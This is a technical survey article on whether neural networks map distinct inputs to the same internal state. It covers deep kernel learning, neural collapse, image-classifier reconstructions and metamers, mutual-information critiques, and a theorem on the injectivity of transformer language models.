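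Features that lie close together make the determinant small. For two inputs with no noise and a kernel that gives each a variance of 1, K has ones on the diagonal and their correlation r elsewhere, so its determinant is 1 − r². With the common Gaussian kernel, r = exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between the features and ℓ is a length scale. The determinant is 0.63 if the features are one length scale apart, 0.01 if they are a tenth of a length scale apart, and zero if they are identical. Its contribution to the log-likelihood, −½ log(1 − r²), rises from 0.23 to 2.3 and then to infinity.

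One might expect the fit term to resist this. Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, show that it always has the same value at the optimum. Suppose the kernel has an adjustable overall scale, as nearly all kernels in use do, and write K + σ²I as sA, where s is the scale. The log-likelihood, apart from a constant, becomes

−(N/2) log s − ½ log|A| − yᵀA⁻¹y/(2s).

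For a given A, this is highest at s = yᵀA⁻¹y/N, where the last term equals −N/2 regardless of the features. Van Amersfoort and colleagues conclude that once s is at its optimum, training can reduce the penalty only by lowering log|A|, which it does by moving features together. They argue that the likelihood can grow without limit if the network can place features arbitrarily close together and the learned noise goes to zero. In practice, the network's limited capacity prevents this.

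Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), who include the developers of deep kernel learning, object in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* that the best s itself depends on the features and the data. Substituting it gives

−(N/2) log(yᵀA⁻¹y/N) − ½ log|A| + constant,

so the fit to the data still matters, through the first term.

In the example with two inputs, if both have the value 1, the expression equals ½ log((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which grows without limit as the features merge. If their values are 1 and −1, it equals ½ log((1 − r)/(1 + r)), which falls without limit. Without noise, merging the inputs therefore raises the objective when their values agree and lowers it when they differ. Van Amersfoort and colleagues are right that merging features can raise the likelihood indefinitely, but whether it does depends on more than the determinant, as Wilson and colleagues point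 out.

Wilson and colleagues also point out that an ordinary Gaussian process could lower its determinant by choosing a very long length scale, and in practice it does not. But an ordinary kernel has only a few adjustable numbers, so it can hardly raise the correlations without spoiling the fit. Ober and colleagues argue that a network has enough freedom to raise the correlations and still fit the data. They trained one on 200 points from a simple curve and got a jagged fit, with correlations close to 1 across the whole range of inputs. The fit term settled near −100, or −N/2, and runs that ended with weaker correlations had a lower likelihood. An ordinary Gaussian process fitted the same data smoothly. Training on small random batches reduced the problem, as did averaging over many possible networks instead of choosing one.

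A correlation close to 1 is evidence that inputs nearly collide, not that they collide exactly. The jagged curve shows that the network still distinguished neighbouring inputs, since it gave them different predictions. Because K contains only training inputs, the penalty does not directly reward mapping unfamiliar inputs to the same features as familiar ones. This can still happen as a side effect when the network compresses the whole space to bring the training features together, and no term in the objective discourages it.

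### Words that play the same role

Merging can also allow a network to generalise. Laurent and colleagues studied an artificial language of 1,200 words, with 400 for each of three concepts (vegetable, dairy and meat). Each of 1,000 classes has its own sequence of 15 concepts, such as "dairy, vegetable, meat, …", and includes every 15-word sentence that follows that sequence. Replacing "potato" with "leek" therefore never changes a sentence's class.

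Each class contains about 10³⁹ possible sentences, and in most experiments the network was trained on five of them. A network that gives all vegetables the same vector can classify sentences with new word combinations, because the later layer receives only the sequence of concepts.

Laurent and colleagues compared two small networks. The simpler one gives each word an embedding of 100 numbers, joins the embeddings of a sentence's 15 words and applies a linear layer. The other also applies layer normalisation to each embedding. In some experiments, all words of a concept were equally common. In others, the second most common word appeared half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on, roughly as in natural language. The table shows their accuracy on new sentences.

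| Word frequencies | Training sentences per class | Without layer normalisation | With layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| Unequal | 500 | 100% | 100% |
| Unequal | 5 | 45% | 100% |
| Unequal, no weight decay | 5 | 66% | 100% |

When all words were equally common, the embeddings of each concept gathered near one point, and the three points formed an equilateral triangle. When some words were more common than others and there was no normalisation, the embeddings of each concept still pointed in the same direction, but those of common words were longer. With only five sentences per class, a class might by chance have common vegetables in one position and rare ones in another. The linear layer then learned weights of different sizes for positions that should count equally, and accuracy fell. Layer normalisation prevents this by removing the differences in length.

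Three theorems explain these patterns for an idealised version of the task, with unlimited training sentences, weight decay and a set of classes in which no concept or position is special:

- If all words of a concept are equally common, giving them identical embeddings minimises the loss of the simpler network.
- If their frequencies differ and the classes include every possible sequence of concepts, identical embeddings are not even a stationary point of the simpler network's loss, meaning that small changes to the weights could lower it. When embeddings of the same concept share a direction, more common words must have longer ones at any stationary point.
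- With layer normalisation, identical vectors after the normalisation minimise the loss whatever the frequencies.

Under a further technical condition, every minimum in the first and third cases has this form. The best network for the task then gives "potato" and "leek" exactly the same vector, so it is not injective, and no later layer can recover which word was in the sentence. This result is stronger than neural collapse because the merging affects the first layer and extends to sentences outside the training set.

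The second theorem shows how much can depend on one layer. In that arrangement, two words with different frequencies never have the same embedding, so the simpler network can still tell them apart by length. Layer normalisation would discard exactly this difference. (Laurent and colleagues use a version without the small constant that normally leaves a trace of the scale.)

Training came close to the ideal solution without reaching it. For the experiment with equal frequencies, the first theorem predicts that every embedding has a length of 1.422. The measured lengths averaged 1.41 with a standard deviation of 0.13, so the embeddings were not all identical.

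Laurent and colleagues also found merging in small transformers, the architecture behind most language models. They trained a two-layer model to classify sentences from the same artificial language and another to predict the next word. In both models, words belonging to the same concept had nearly the same embedding. In another experiment, words formed concepts, concepts formed larger units, and those units formed even larger ones. A network with one hidden layer per level merged equivalent segments at the matching layer. The evidence for these cases is two-dimensional plots of the states, which cannot distinguish equal states from very close ones. Natural language also has few words as interchangeable as the vegetables in the artificial language, since even close synonyms tend to appear in different contexts.

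### Flat minima and insensitive networks

A more general pressure may come from how training sets the weights. Training with small batches and large steps often ends at a flat minimum, a point where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown, 2023) builds on earlier work to show that a network at a flat minimum also tends to react little to small changes in its input.

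The reason lies in the first layer, which multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W. Changing x by a small amount δ changes Wx by Wδ. Adding Wδxᵀ/‖x‖² to W and leaving x alone has the same effect. Every small change to the input therefore has the same effect as some small change to the weights, so if no small change to the weights alters the output much, no small change to the input does either.

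Chen and colleagues turn this into a bound for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly under squared error:

average sensitivity ≤ ‖W‖ · √(average of 1/‖x‖²) · √S.

The sensitivity at an input is the largest factor by which the network stretches a small change to that input. The sharpness S is the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight. If the other factors stay the same, reducing the sharpness to a quarter halves the upper limit on the sensitivity.

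In experiments with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, larger training steps led to flatter minima and lower sensitivity. Flatness was only part of the explanation, because in one set of runs the sharpness stopped falling after about 50,000 steps while the network continued to shrink small volumes of input space.

The bound does not show that different inputs collide. A network that divides every input by 1,000 is very insensitive but still gives different inputs different outputs. Chen and colleagues stress that their bounds do not guarantee compression either, because larger weights can raise the upper limit even as sharpness falls.

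The corresponding bound for the state just before the last layer is useful only if there are at least as many classes as numbers in the state. A typical classifier with ten classes and hundreds of features does not meet this condition. A language model can meet it, because it chooses among tens of thousands of tokens and its state often has only a few thousand numbers. Chen and colleagues note that other researchers have observed generalised forms of neural collapse in such settings, but they leave open how these relate to flatness.

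The original account of neural collapse does not directly apply to language models, because it describes what happens after training error reaches zero. That error cannot reach zero if two training documents begin with the same words and then diverge, because no model can predict the next token correctly in both. The loss still favors similar representations for prompts that require the same prediction, but the model must also distinguish prompts that require different ones.

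## How much do image classifiers lose, and at what depth?

A classifier takes in a 224 × 224 pixel photograph as about 150,000 numbers and outputs a label, so it has to discard most differences between photographs somewhere. Researchers have tried to find where by measuring how tightly each class clusters at each layer, trying to reconstruct the photograph from a layer's state, and searching for other images that produce the same state. Most of these tests can show only that images produce nearly the same state, not exactly the same one.

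### The layer where classes separate

In neural collapse, the features of each class in a classifier's last layer shrink towards one point. Rangamani, Lindegaard and colleagues tested whether earlier layers also collapse in *Feature learning in deep classifiers through Intermediate Neural Collapse* (2023). They computed the ratio of within-class to total variance at every layer of fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, using four datasets of small images, and counted a layer as collapsed if the ratio was below about 0.2. In networks whose last layer collapsed, some intermediate layer had also collapsed, as had every layer after it. In a ten-layer fully connected network for MNIST digits, layers 7 to 10 were collapsed.

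Rangamani and colleagues fixed the weights of those four layers to a standard symmetric pattern, trained only the layers before them, and got the same accuracy as when they trained every layer. When they fixed some of the earlier layers too, accuracy fell.

A ratio of 0.2 still leaves a fifth of the variance within classes, so it is a much weaker condition than the limit that Papyan and colleagues described. The shrinking continues in the collapsed layers of the fully connected and residual networks, where the ten largest singular values of the weights, one per class, were much larger than the rest. Such a layer passes on differences along about ten directions and shrinks the others. This does not establish a collision, because the small singular values are not zero.

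Differences within a class occupied many directions in the earlier layers, and the number fell only in the collapsed layers, so these differences do not shrink steadily from the first layer either. *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (Parker, Onal and colleagues, 2023) also found some collapse in most intermediate layers, usually more in deeper ones.

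*On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks* (Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul, 2022) defines a network's effective depth as the first layer where assigning each training image to the class with the nearest mean makes almost no mistakes. In convolutional networks with eight or more hidden layers, trained on CIFAR-10, this rule was right for nearly all training images from the eighth layer onwards, regardless of how many layers followed. Galanti and colleagues propose that each dataset has such a minimal depth, and that a network's effective depth reaches it but does not exceed it, however many layers the network has.

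The effective depth depends on the labels. With a 1% error tolerance, a ten-layer network trained on MNIST had an effective depth of 5 when all the labels were correct and 10 when 2% of them were random. With wrong labels, the network must give different answers for digits that look alike, which presumably prevents it from grouping them early.

A layer can separate every class perfectly without collapsing the classes or even merging any two images. In the earlier example, two cats had the states 1 and 3 and two dogs had 7 and 9. The nearest-mean rule already classifies all four correctly, although the two cats are still 2 apart.

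### Rebuilding the input from a layer's state

In *Depth and Representation in Vision Models*, Badger (2022) tested what a layer keeps by trying to recover a photograph from the layer's output. The search starts with random pixels and adjusts them step by step until the layer's output is close to its output for the photograph. If no other image gives nearly the same output, a successful search must end near the original.

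The main test used ResNet50, a residual network whose layers form five stages, and a photograph of a Dalmatian. The search recovered the dog's pattern of spots from the first three stages of the trained network, but the last two stages yielded a cartoon-like dog with different spots.

Training was not the main cause of this loss, since the spots also disappeared at the fourth stage of a ResNet50 with random weights. This stage outputs about 369,000 numbers, more than the 268,000 in the image Badger used, so its size alone does not explain the loss. By then the network had already applied pooling, strided convolutions and ReLU, all of which can merge inputs.

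Training on ImageNet sharpened reconstructions from the early stages, even for a Tesla coil, which is not among the 1,000 classes. It didn't sharpen those from the late stages. Badger trained another ResNet50 to assign random labels to 10,000 images of pure noise instead. Reconstructions of natural images from its third and fourth stages were less clear than those from an untrained network, and those from its middle and deeper layers looked like the training noise.

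All of these matches were approximate. In the last stage of the untrained network, the distance between the two outputs fell towards zero while the distance between the two images grew. Badger takes this as evidence of exact collisions, because the images should not consistently move apart if the network merely shrinks some differences. The argument is suggestive, but a search in a nonlinear network can also drift along directions that the network shrinks strongly, even if there are no exact collisions.

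Another of Badger's experiments shows how similar the two cases can look. It used an untrained three-layer network with no activation functions and with every layer as wide as the input, which made it invertible. Badger added noise of about a thousandth to the output and computed the exact inverse. The recovered image was typically more than a million times as far from the original as a slightly altered copy used for comparison. No two inputs produced the same output, but the image could not be recovered at that level of noise.

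### Which layers lose the most?

Since Badger's search runs through all the layers up to the chosen one, it cannot tell which of them lost the spots. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of its own input each convolution keeps. They studied nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. For every convolution, they collected the small patches of numbers that its filters read and fitted a linear decoder that predicts each patch from the layer's output at that position. They scored the decoder on new patches by

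R² = 1 − (mean squared error / variance of the patches),

which is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for always guessing the average patch.

In seven of the nine networks, the score fell from about 1.0 in the first layer whose filters cover more than one position to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last such layer. The other two networks, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0, were designed to be small and fast. MobileNetV2 still scored 0.66 in its last such layer, and EfficientNet-B0's score rose from 0.49 to 0.79 between its last two.

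The drop has more to do with how much each layer compresses than with its depth. Spiridonov and colleagues measured a layer's effective compression by counting the directions needed to account for 98% of the variance of its patches and dividing by its number of outputs. For example, a layer whose patches need 300 directions and that has 100 outputs has an effective compression of 3. In every network, layers with more compression tended to score lower, with rank correlations between −0.55 and −0.91. Layers with an effective compression below 1 scored close to 1 at any depth.

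Across all of ResNet50's layers, depth did not significantly predict the score. Its blocks alternate between layers that reduce the number of channels and layers that expand it. The expanding layers scored about 1.0 throughout the network, while the reducing ones started at 0.84 and got worse with depth. A layer's input and output sizes don't determine its score either. Four ResNet50 layers with the same dimensions scored 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38, because their patches varied along different numbers of directions.

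Spiridonov and colleagues also compared each trained layer with a random layer of the same shape, given the same patches. Trained layers kept more than random ones in some networks and less in others. To find out why, they copied single properties of the trained weights into random layers. Copying the singular vectors, which determine the directions a layer responds to, raised the score in 11 of 13 models. Copying the singular values, which determine how strongly it responds to each direction, tended to lower the score, as did matching how often each output was active. Some effects of training therefore raise the score while others lower it, and the balance differs between architectures.

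A low score does not imply a collision. The earlier example layer, which reduces two pixels to p + √2·q, gives every pair of whole-number pixel values its own output. Yet if the pixels vary independently and equally, the best linear decoder recovers only half of their variance, so the layer would score 0.5. The scores are lower bounds on how much can be recovered, and larger nonlinear decoders did recover more from the layers that compress. In a residual network, the skip path may also still carry what a convolution drops.

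### Different images with matching features

The opposite approach is to look for images that a network cannot tell apart. In *Approximate Feature Collisions in Neural Nets* (2019), Li, Zhang and Malik worked out how large a set of inputs can produce the same output from a ReLU layer. If the layer has d inputs and N₊ of its outputs are positive for a given image, with N₊ smaller than d, the inputs that produce the same output as that image generally fill a polytope (a flat-sided region) with at least d − N₊ dimensions.

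The first layer of Li and colleagues' MNIST network turned 784 pixels into 256 numbers. If pixels can take any value, at least 528 independent directions of change therefore have no effect on this layer's output, so exact collisions must exist. The collisions the researchers found were approximate because their numerical search only brings the features close.

Li and colleagues searched for the corners of such a polytope. For a target image of a 7, they found one set of five corners that still looked like sevens and another that clearly did not. They then drew 2,000 random mixtures of the corners in each set, and the network classified every one as a 7 with a confidence of about 1.0. The corners were on average 12–13% as far apart as two random images from the dataset.

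To find differences people would notice, they also searched among images made from patches of real photographs. Starting from a picture of a church, they matched the features of a cleaver in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier. The network classified all 2,000 mixtures of the resulting images as cleavers, with an average confidence of 0.80.

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues produced different-looking images that matched exactly, but only in the classifier's final scores. They built an invertible network whose output has as many numbers as its input. The first 1,000 numbers are the scores for the ImageNet classes, and only these are used for classification. They combined the scores from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image had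 exactly the same scores as the first photograph but looked like the second.

The network is injective, so its full output still differs for the two images even though their scores match. Some different images must share scores, because there are only 1,000 scores for about 150,000 numbers, but those images could have looked alike. In this network, the numbers outside the scores determined almost everything a person would see. The network classified images about as well as ResNet-18, with an error of 29.5% compared with 30.4%. A step-by-step search on ResNet-152, which is not invertible, gave similar results, though the scores matched only approximately.

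The same failure occurred in a task with no limit on training data. The network had to tell whether a point in 100 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or radius 10. It was always right on ordinary test points, yet Jacobsen and colleagues could move points from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's prediction.

"Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability" attributes the problem to cross-entropy, which rewards a network for predicting the label but doesn't require it to use every feature that could predict it. The paper's remedy is to train a second classifier to predict the label from the outputs that the first classifier ignores, and to train the network to make that second classifier fail. This forces information about the class out of the ignored outputs.

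In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested at which stage of a network matching images stop being recognisable to people. Metamers are physically different stimuli that a system responds to in the same way, such as two mixtures of light that look like the same colour. To make a model metamer, Feather and colleagues started with noise and adjusted it until the network's activations at one stage matched those for a natural image. They accepted the result only if the match was far better than between random pairs of training images and the network assigned the metamer and the natural image to the same class. In residual networks, they used only stages where the skip path had rejoined the main path, so that all later stages had to match as well.

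About 20 people in each experiment then sorted the images into 16 categories. For all ten standard vision networks, metamers from early stages closely resembled the original images. People's accuracy fell with depth and was near chance at the latest stages, where many metamers looked like noise. Results were much the same for networks trained without labels and for two networks that recognise spoken words.

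Other networks usually failed to recognise these metamers too. Much of what a network ignores is therefore specific to that network rather than required by the task. Training on images with small changes designed to fool the network made the metamers easier for people to recognise, although those from late stages were still harder to recognise than natural images. Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) have begun to measure people's own metamers directly in *MAME*.

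The two states in Feather's experiments matched closely but not exactly, with correlations near 1, and the experiments involved artificial inputs. When an image that looks like noise to us produces nearly the same state as an image of a dog, the network merges, or nearly merges, very different points in the space of all possible images. This does not show that any two natural photographs have the same state. Merging anywhere in that space matters for a method that must recognise unfamiliar inputs, while a method that only compares ordinary photographs depends on the separation margin among those photographs.

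### Exact overlaps in small ReLU networks

*A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks* (Beshkov, 2025) gives a way to compute exact collisions, where different inputs produce the same output. A ReLU network divides its input space into flat-sided regions and applies one linear map plus a constant in each. It can merge inputs in two ways. The map within a region may lose a dimension, as ReLU(x) does for all negative x. The outputs of two regions may also overlap, even if each region keeps its own points distinct. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is injective on the negative numbers and on the positive numbers, but sends both −2 and 2 to 2.

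Beshkov finds overlaps by taking a data point in one region and using linear programming to check whether any point in another region has exactly the same output. The test needs no threshold for how close two outputs must be to count as the same, and its only error comes from the computer's rounding.

Beshkov applied it to networks that classified points on four nested shapes with alternating labels. The shapes were circles, ordinary spheres, or three-dimensional spheres in four-dimensional space. The networks had five hidden layers of 25 neurons and two outputs. In the network whose layers Beshkov plots, overlaps appeared only in the last layer, both before and after training. This layer reduces 25 numbers to two, so some merging was unavoidable for both kinds of sphere.

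After training, the networks had more overlapping regions, but these regions had a smaller volume. The increase in number was statistically significant for both kinds of sphere but not for circles. Regions that did not overlap also shrank, so the smaller volume alone does not mean that training made the networks more injective.

The same method shows how much the result can depend on whether near collisions count or only exact ones. Naitzat and colleagues (2020) had used distances between states to count the separate pieces and holes in a dataset at each layer. In one dataset, a class consisted of nine separate disks, and the count fell quickly in the first few layers. Beshkov repeated the analysis with smaller samples and got the same rapid fall, but the count based on exact overlaps fell much more gradually. The early layers had apparently moved or twisted the pieces so that they looked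 joined, without giving their points the same state.

Beshkov's method examines only regions that contain a data point, so it can miss collisions with empty regions. It can also report a collision with a point that lies in an occupied region but could never occur as real data. Describing the regions becomes impractical when the input has many dimensions, so the method can't be used on a network like ResNet50.

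### Why mutual information is a poor test

Older research tried to measure the loss in bits, using the mutual information between an input and a state. This is the average amount that knowing one reveals about the other. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that as small networks train, the state first gains information about the label and then, in a longer second phase, loses information about the input. They argued that this compression helps explain why deep networks do well on new data.

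The definition shows what is wrong with this measure:

I(X; T) = H(T) − H(T | X).

Here H is the entropy, or uncertainty, in bits. In a deterministic network, the input determines the state, so if the number of possible states is finite, the second term is zero and the mutual information equals H(T). Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's dataset had 4,096 different inputs. If a layer gives each input its own state and all inputs are equally likely, H(T) is log₂ 4,096, or 12 bits, throughout training. Goldfeld and colleagues note that the mutual information cannot fluctuate in a deterministic network with strictly increasing activation functions such as tanh.

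In an injective network with continuous inputs, the mutual information between the input and a layer's output is infinite, but it can also be infinite in a network that isn't injective. For example, a layer that keeps one of two continuous pixel values and drops the other merges infinitely many inputs, yet its mutual information with the input is still infinite.

The reported compression came from binning, which divides each activation's range into bins and treats all values in a bin as equal. Suppose four equally likely inputs have the tanh outputs −0.62, −0.21, 0.24 and 0.68. With bins of width 0.1, they fall into four different bins, and the estimate is 2 bits. If training moves the outputs to −0.98, −0.96, 0.95 and 0.97, they occupy only two bins and the estimate drops to 1 bit. The four outputs are still different, so the true value remains 2 bits.

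Saxe and colleagues (2018) repeated the original experiment with ReLU instead of tanh, and the compression phase disappeared. They argued that the compression had occurred because tanh levels off at −1 and 1, which pushes many outputs into the outermost bins. According to *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025), their ReLU networks generalised well without compression. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) describes a similar comparison in which the binned estimate rose in every ReLU layer and fell only in the last layer, which used a sigmoid, another function that levels off at both ends.

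*Information Bottleneck* (2021) recounts that a published response accused the critics of not knowing how to estimate mutual information and presented a ReLU network that did show both phases. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) also found compression in some ReLU networks, using a different estimator.

Goldfeld and colleagues explained that the binned estimates had been tracking clustering. During training, the states of inputs from the same class move closer together, so more of them share a bin. Binning takes little compute and detects real clustering, but states that share a bin may only be close, not identical. Mutual information becomes meaningful if the network adds noise to its states, because noise makes nearby states hard to distinguish. Even then, according to them, it only tracks the same clustering.

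Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, avoided the problem by studying layers whose neurons output only 0 or 1. Such a layer has finitely many states, so its mutual information with the input is finite and falls below the entropy of the inputs only if some inputs produce the same state. It is still difficult to estimate, because with N test images the standard estimate cannot exceed log₂ N, and it equals this maximum whenever every image produces a different state. For 10,000 images, Nothnagel and Geiger consider the estimate reliable only in layers with up to ten neurons.

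In a study of 375 binary networks trained on four datasets, the mutual information ended at least 25% below its peak in most experiments. In one network trained on MNIST, it ended slightly above 3.32 bits, or log₂ 10, which indicates that most of the 10,000 test images shared ten states, corresponding to the ten digits. These are exact collisions between real test images, unlike most of the matches above. But ten binary neurons have only 1,024 possible states, so many of the images would have to share a state even without training.

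The binary networks are also a cleaner test of the original claim that compression helps networks generalise. Stronger compression did not consistently go with better accuracy on new images, and the relationship varied with the dataset, the architecture and the amount of weight decay.

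## Do language models keep every prompt distinct?

A language model reads a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its context window limits how many tokens it can accept, so the number of possible prompts is finite. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a window of 1,024, which allows about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues proved in 2025 that a model of this kind almost surely gives each possible prompt a different last-token state.

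### What the theorem covers

The theorem is about decoder-only transformers, the architecture of GPT-2, Llama and most other large language models. Such a model turns each token into a vector, adds a vector for its position, and passes the results through a stack of blocks. In each block, attention heads give each position a weighted average of information from itself and earlier positions. A small network, the MLP, then transforms each position's vector separately. Skip connections add the input of each of these two steps to its output.

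Let θ be the model's parameters and r(s; θ) the last-token state of the prompt s. Suppose we draw θ at random from a distribution with a density, so that any set with zero volume has probability zero, and then train the model for any finite number of gradient steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. With probability one, the trained model has r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ) for every pair of different prompts s and s′ up to the context length.

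A network with a single weight θ shows what "with probability one" means here. It outputs GELU(θx), where GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU that multiplies a number z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The inputs 1 and 2 give the same output only if θ is 0 or about −0.51, and a weight drawn from a continuous distribution has probability zero of equaling either value. With ReLU instead, both inputs give 0 whenever θ is negative, so a weight drawn from a continuous distribution symmetric around 0 gives them the same output half the time.

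### One separating setting is enough

GELU behaves better than ReLU because it is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals a convergent power series. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume. ReLU is not real-analytic, and it is zero on half the number line but positive on the other half.

For two prompts s and s′, Nikolaou and colleagues consider the function

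h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²,

which is zero exactly when the prompts collide. The transformer consists of operations that are analytic in the parameters, namely matrix products, exponentials, analytic activations, and layer normalisation with a positive constant added to the variance. Combining such operations gives another analytic function, so h is analytic too. Either the two prompts collide for every θ, or they collide only on a set of measure zero. To rule out the first possibility, it is enough to find one θ that separates them.

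If two prompts end in different tokens, it is easy to find weights that give them different outputs. Setting every block's weights to zero switches the blocks off, so the skip paths carry the last token's embedding unchanged to the output. The outputs then differ as long as the two tokens have different embeddings. If the prompts have different lengths, different position vectors also make the outputs differ.

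"The dog slept" and "the cat slept" are harder to separate because they have the same length and the same last word. For such pairs, Nikolaou and colleagues keep one attention head in the first block and switch off everything else. They choose its weights so that the last position gives nearly all its attention to the first position where the prompts differ. The head copies a sizeable number from there if the word is "dog" and almost nothing if it is "cat", and the skip paths carry this difference to the output. The construction needs three perpendicular vectors, each with entries that sum to zero, so the states must have at least four dimensions, and those of the smallest GPT-2 have 768.

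For each pair of prompts, some parameter setting separates them, and this setting can differ from pair to pair. For example, "the dog slept" and "the cat slept" collide when all blocks are switched off, but another setting separates them. Because such a setting exists, each pair collides only on a set of parameters with measure zero. There are finitely many pairs, so the union of these sets also has measure zero, and random parameters separate all the prompts at once with probability one.

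### Why gradient steps do not create collisions

Training could still undo this if it moved many starting weights onto the set where prompts collide. Gradient descent can, in principle, move many starting weights to the same place. For example, with the loss θ² and a step size of ½, the update is θ − ½ · 2θ = 0, so one step sends every starting weight to exactly zero.

Nikolaou and colleagues rule this out by looking at how a gradient step scales small volumes in parameter space. The scaling factor is the absolute value of the determinant of the step's Jacobian, the matrix of its first derivatives. In the θ² example, this determinant is zero everywhere. For a transformer with the usual cross-entropy loss, the determinant is an analytic function of θ, so it is enough to find one point where it is not zero. At θ = 0 it equals

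(1 − η²‖w‖²)ᵈ,

where η is the step size, d is the width of the states, and w is the difference between a uniform distribution over the vocabulary and the target distribution. Since η and ‖w‖ are both below 1, the determinant is positive.

Outside a set of measure zero, a gradient step may stretch or bend a small region of parameter space but does not flatten it to zero volume. So if a step moves a set of starting points onto a set with zero volume, the starting points also have zero volume, and the random initial parameters fall among them with probability zero. The same argument applies to each later step, and to training on small batches in any order.

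The guarantee covers any finite number of training steps, but not the limit. It is compatible with Laurent and colleagues' result that, in an idealised task, the best network gives interchangeable words exactly the same vector, because gradient descent can approach such an optimum and almost surely never reach it. The theorem also sets no lower bound on the separation margin. In the one-weight example with θ = −0.5, the inputs 1 and 2 give distinct but close outputs, about −0.154 and −0.159.

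### How many-to-one parts can keep prompts distinct

Most parts of a transformer can map different points in continuous space to the same output. GELU gives −0.51 and −1.03 almost the same output, which is why the one-weight network has a collision near θ = −0.51. Layer normalisation, as shown earlier, gives the same output for two vectors that differ by the same amount in every coordinate. Attention takes averages, and different sets of vectors can have the same average.

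Layer normalisation and attention can merge different inputs, but they need not make any two prompts collide, because the prompts occupy only finitely many points. In a space with 768 dimensions, the vectors that layer normalisation merges with a given vector form a single line. If the points are placed at random, almost surely no two of them lie on the same such line. An attention head that weighted all words equally and ignored their positions would give the same average for "the dog and the cat slept" and "the cat and the dog slept". Random position vectors and attention weights make the two averages differ.

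The theorem would be false if the model accepted arbitrary vectors instead of tokens. Two input vectors of 768 numbers each contain 1,536 numbers in total, and no continuous map can send all such pairs to a last-token state of 768 numbers without giving some different pairs the same state. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore recommend treating a language model as a function of token sequences rather than embeddings.

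### Where real models depart from the assumptions

Nikolaou and colleagues describe parameter settings that make different prompts collide. Two tokens with the same embedding always cause collisions. Two identical position vectors can also cause them if the remaining weights suppress every other signal of position. Someone could build such a model on purpose, but random initialisation produces one with probability zero.

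Activation functions rarely cause a problem. Nikolaou and colleagues checked 18 well-known models, including Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that all of them use analytic activations. However, seven of the 18, including DeepSeek-V3, are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks and send each token only to those with the highest scores. Their output can jump when the ranking changes, so these models as a whole are not analytic. One could probably repeat the proof for each of the finitely many choices of experts, because the parameter settings that separate two prompts can leave all the experts switched off. The published proof does not do this.

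Standard code does not meet the requirement that the parameters have a density, because it starts the scales of normalisation layers at exactly 1 and most biases at exactly 0. The argument for initialisation still works, because parameter settings that separate prompts can include these fixed values. The argument for training does not carry over directly, because it requires all the parameters to have a joint density before the first step. Adding a tiny random number to each fixed value would meet this requirement.

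The theorem also treats parameters and states as real numbers, while a computer stores them with limited precision. The weights that a computer can store form a finite set, which has measure zero, so the theorem strictly describes an idealised version of any actual model. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) says that GPT-2 meets all the theorem's conditions, which is fair for its architecture but not for the model as it runs on a computer.

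### Earlier and later theorems

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved a weaker result a few months before Nikolaou and colleagues, as part of an argument about interpretability. It showed that a randomly initialised transformer almost surely gives different prompts different full states, meaning the vectors at all positions taken together. If two prompts differ at some position, their vectors at that position differ. For "the dog slept" and "the cat slept", this separates the vectors at "dog" and "cat" but leaves open whether the vectors at "slept", which the model uses to predict the next word, are equal. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that these last vectors also almost surely differ, and that this remains true during training.

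Von Strauss (2025) then worked out the result for the last-token state at each layer separately in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*. The final-layer result doesn't imply the result for earlier layers, because two prompts can share a vector at one position in a middle layer and still differ there in a later layer.

For each layer and each pair of prompts, von Strauss defines the collision set as the parameter settings that give both prompts the same last-token state at that layer. At each layer, either some pair collides for every setting, or the collision-free settings form an open and dense set whose complement has measure zero. "Open" means that a small enough change to a collision-free model's weights creates no collisions, though how small depends on the separation margin. "Dense" means that every colliding setting has collision-free settings arbitrarily close to it.

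The first possibility occurs before the first block, where the last token's state encodes only that token and its position. "The dog slept" and "the cat slept" therefore have the same last-token state there, regardless of the weights.

Less obviously, some newer models can fail to distinguish two prompts because of how they encode position. The formal proof by Nikolaou and colleagues covers models that add a learned vector for each position, as GPT-2 does. Llama and Mistral instead use rotary encoding, which affects only the attention weights between positions. If one prompt is a single token and another is that token twice, all positions start with the same vector. Any weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector, so the two prompts have identical last-token states after every block, whatever the model's weights.

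Many models avoid this collision by putting a start token before every prompt. If attention were spread equally across tokens, the start token would make up half of the average for the shorter prompt and a third for the longer one. The proof for learned position vectors still holds, but a proof for rotary models has to include something like this start token.

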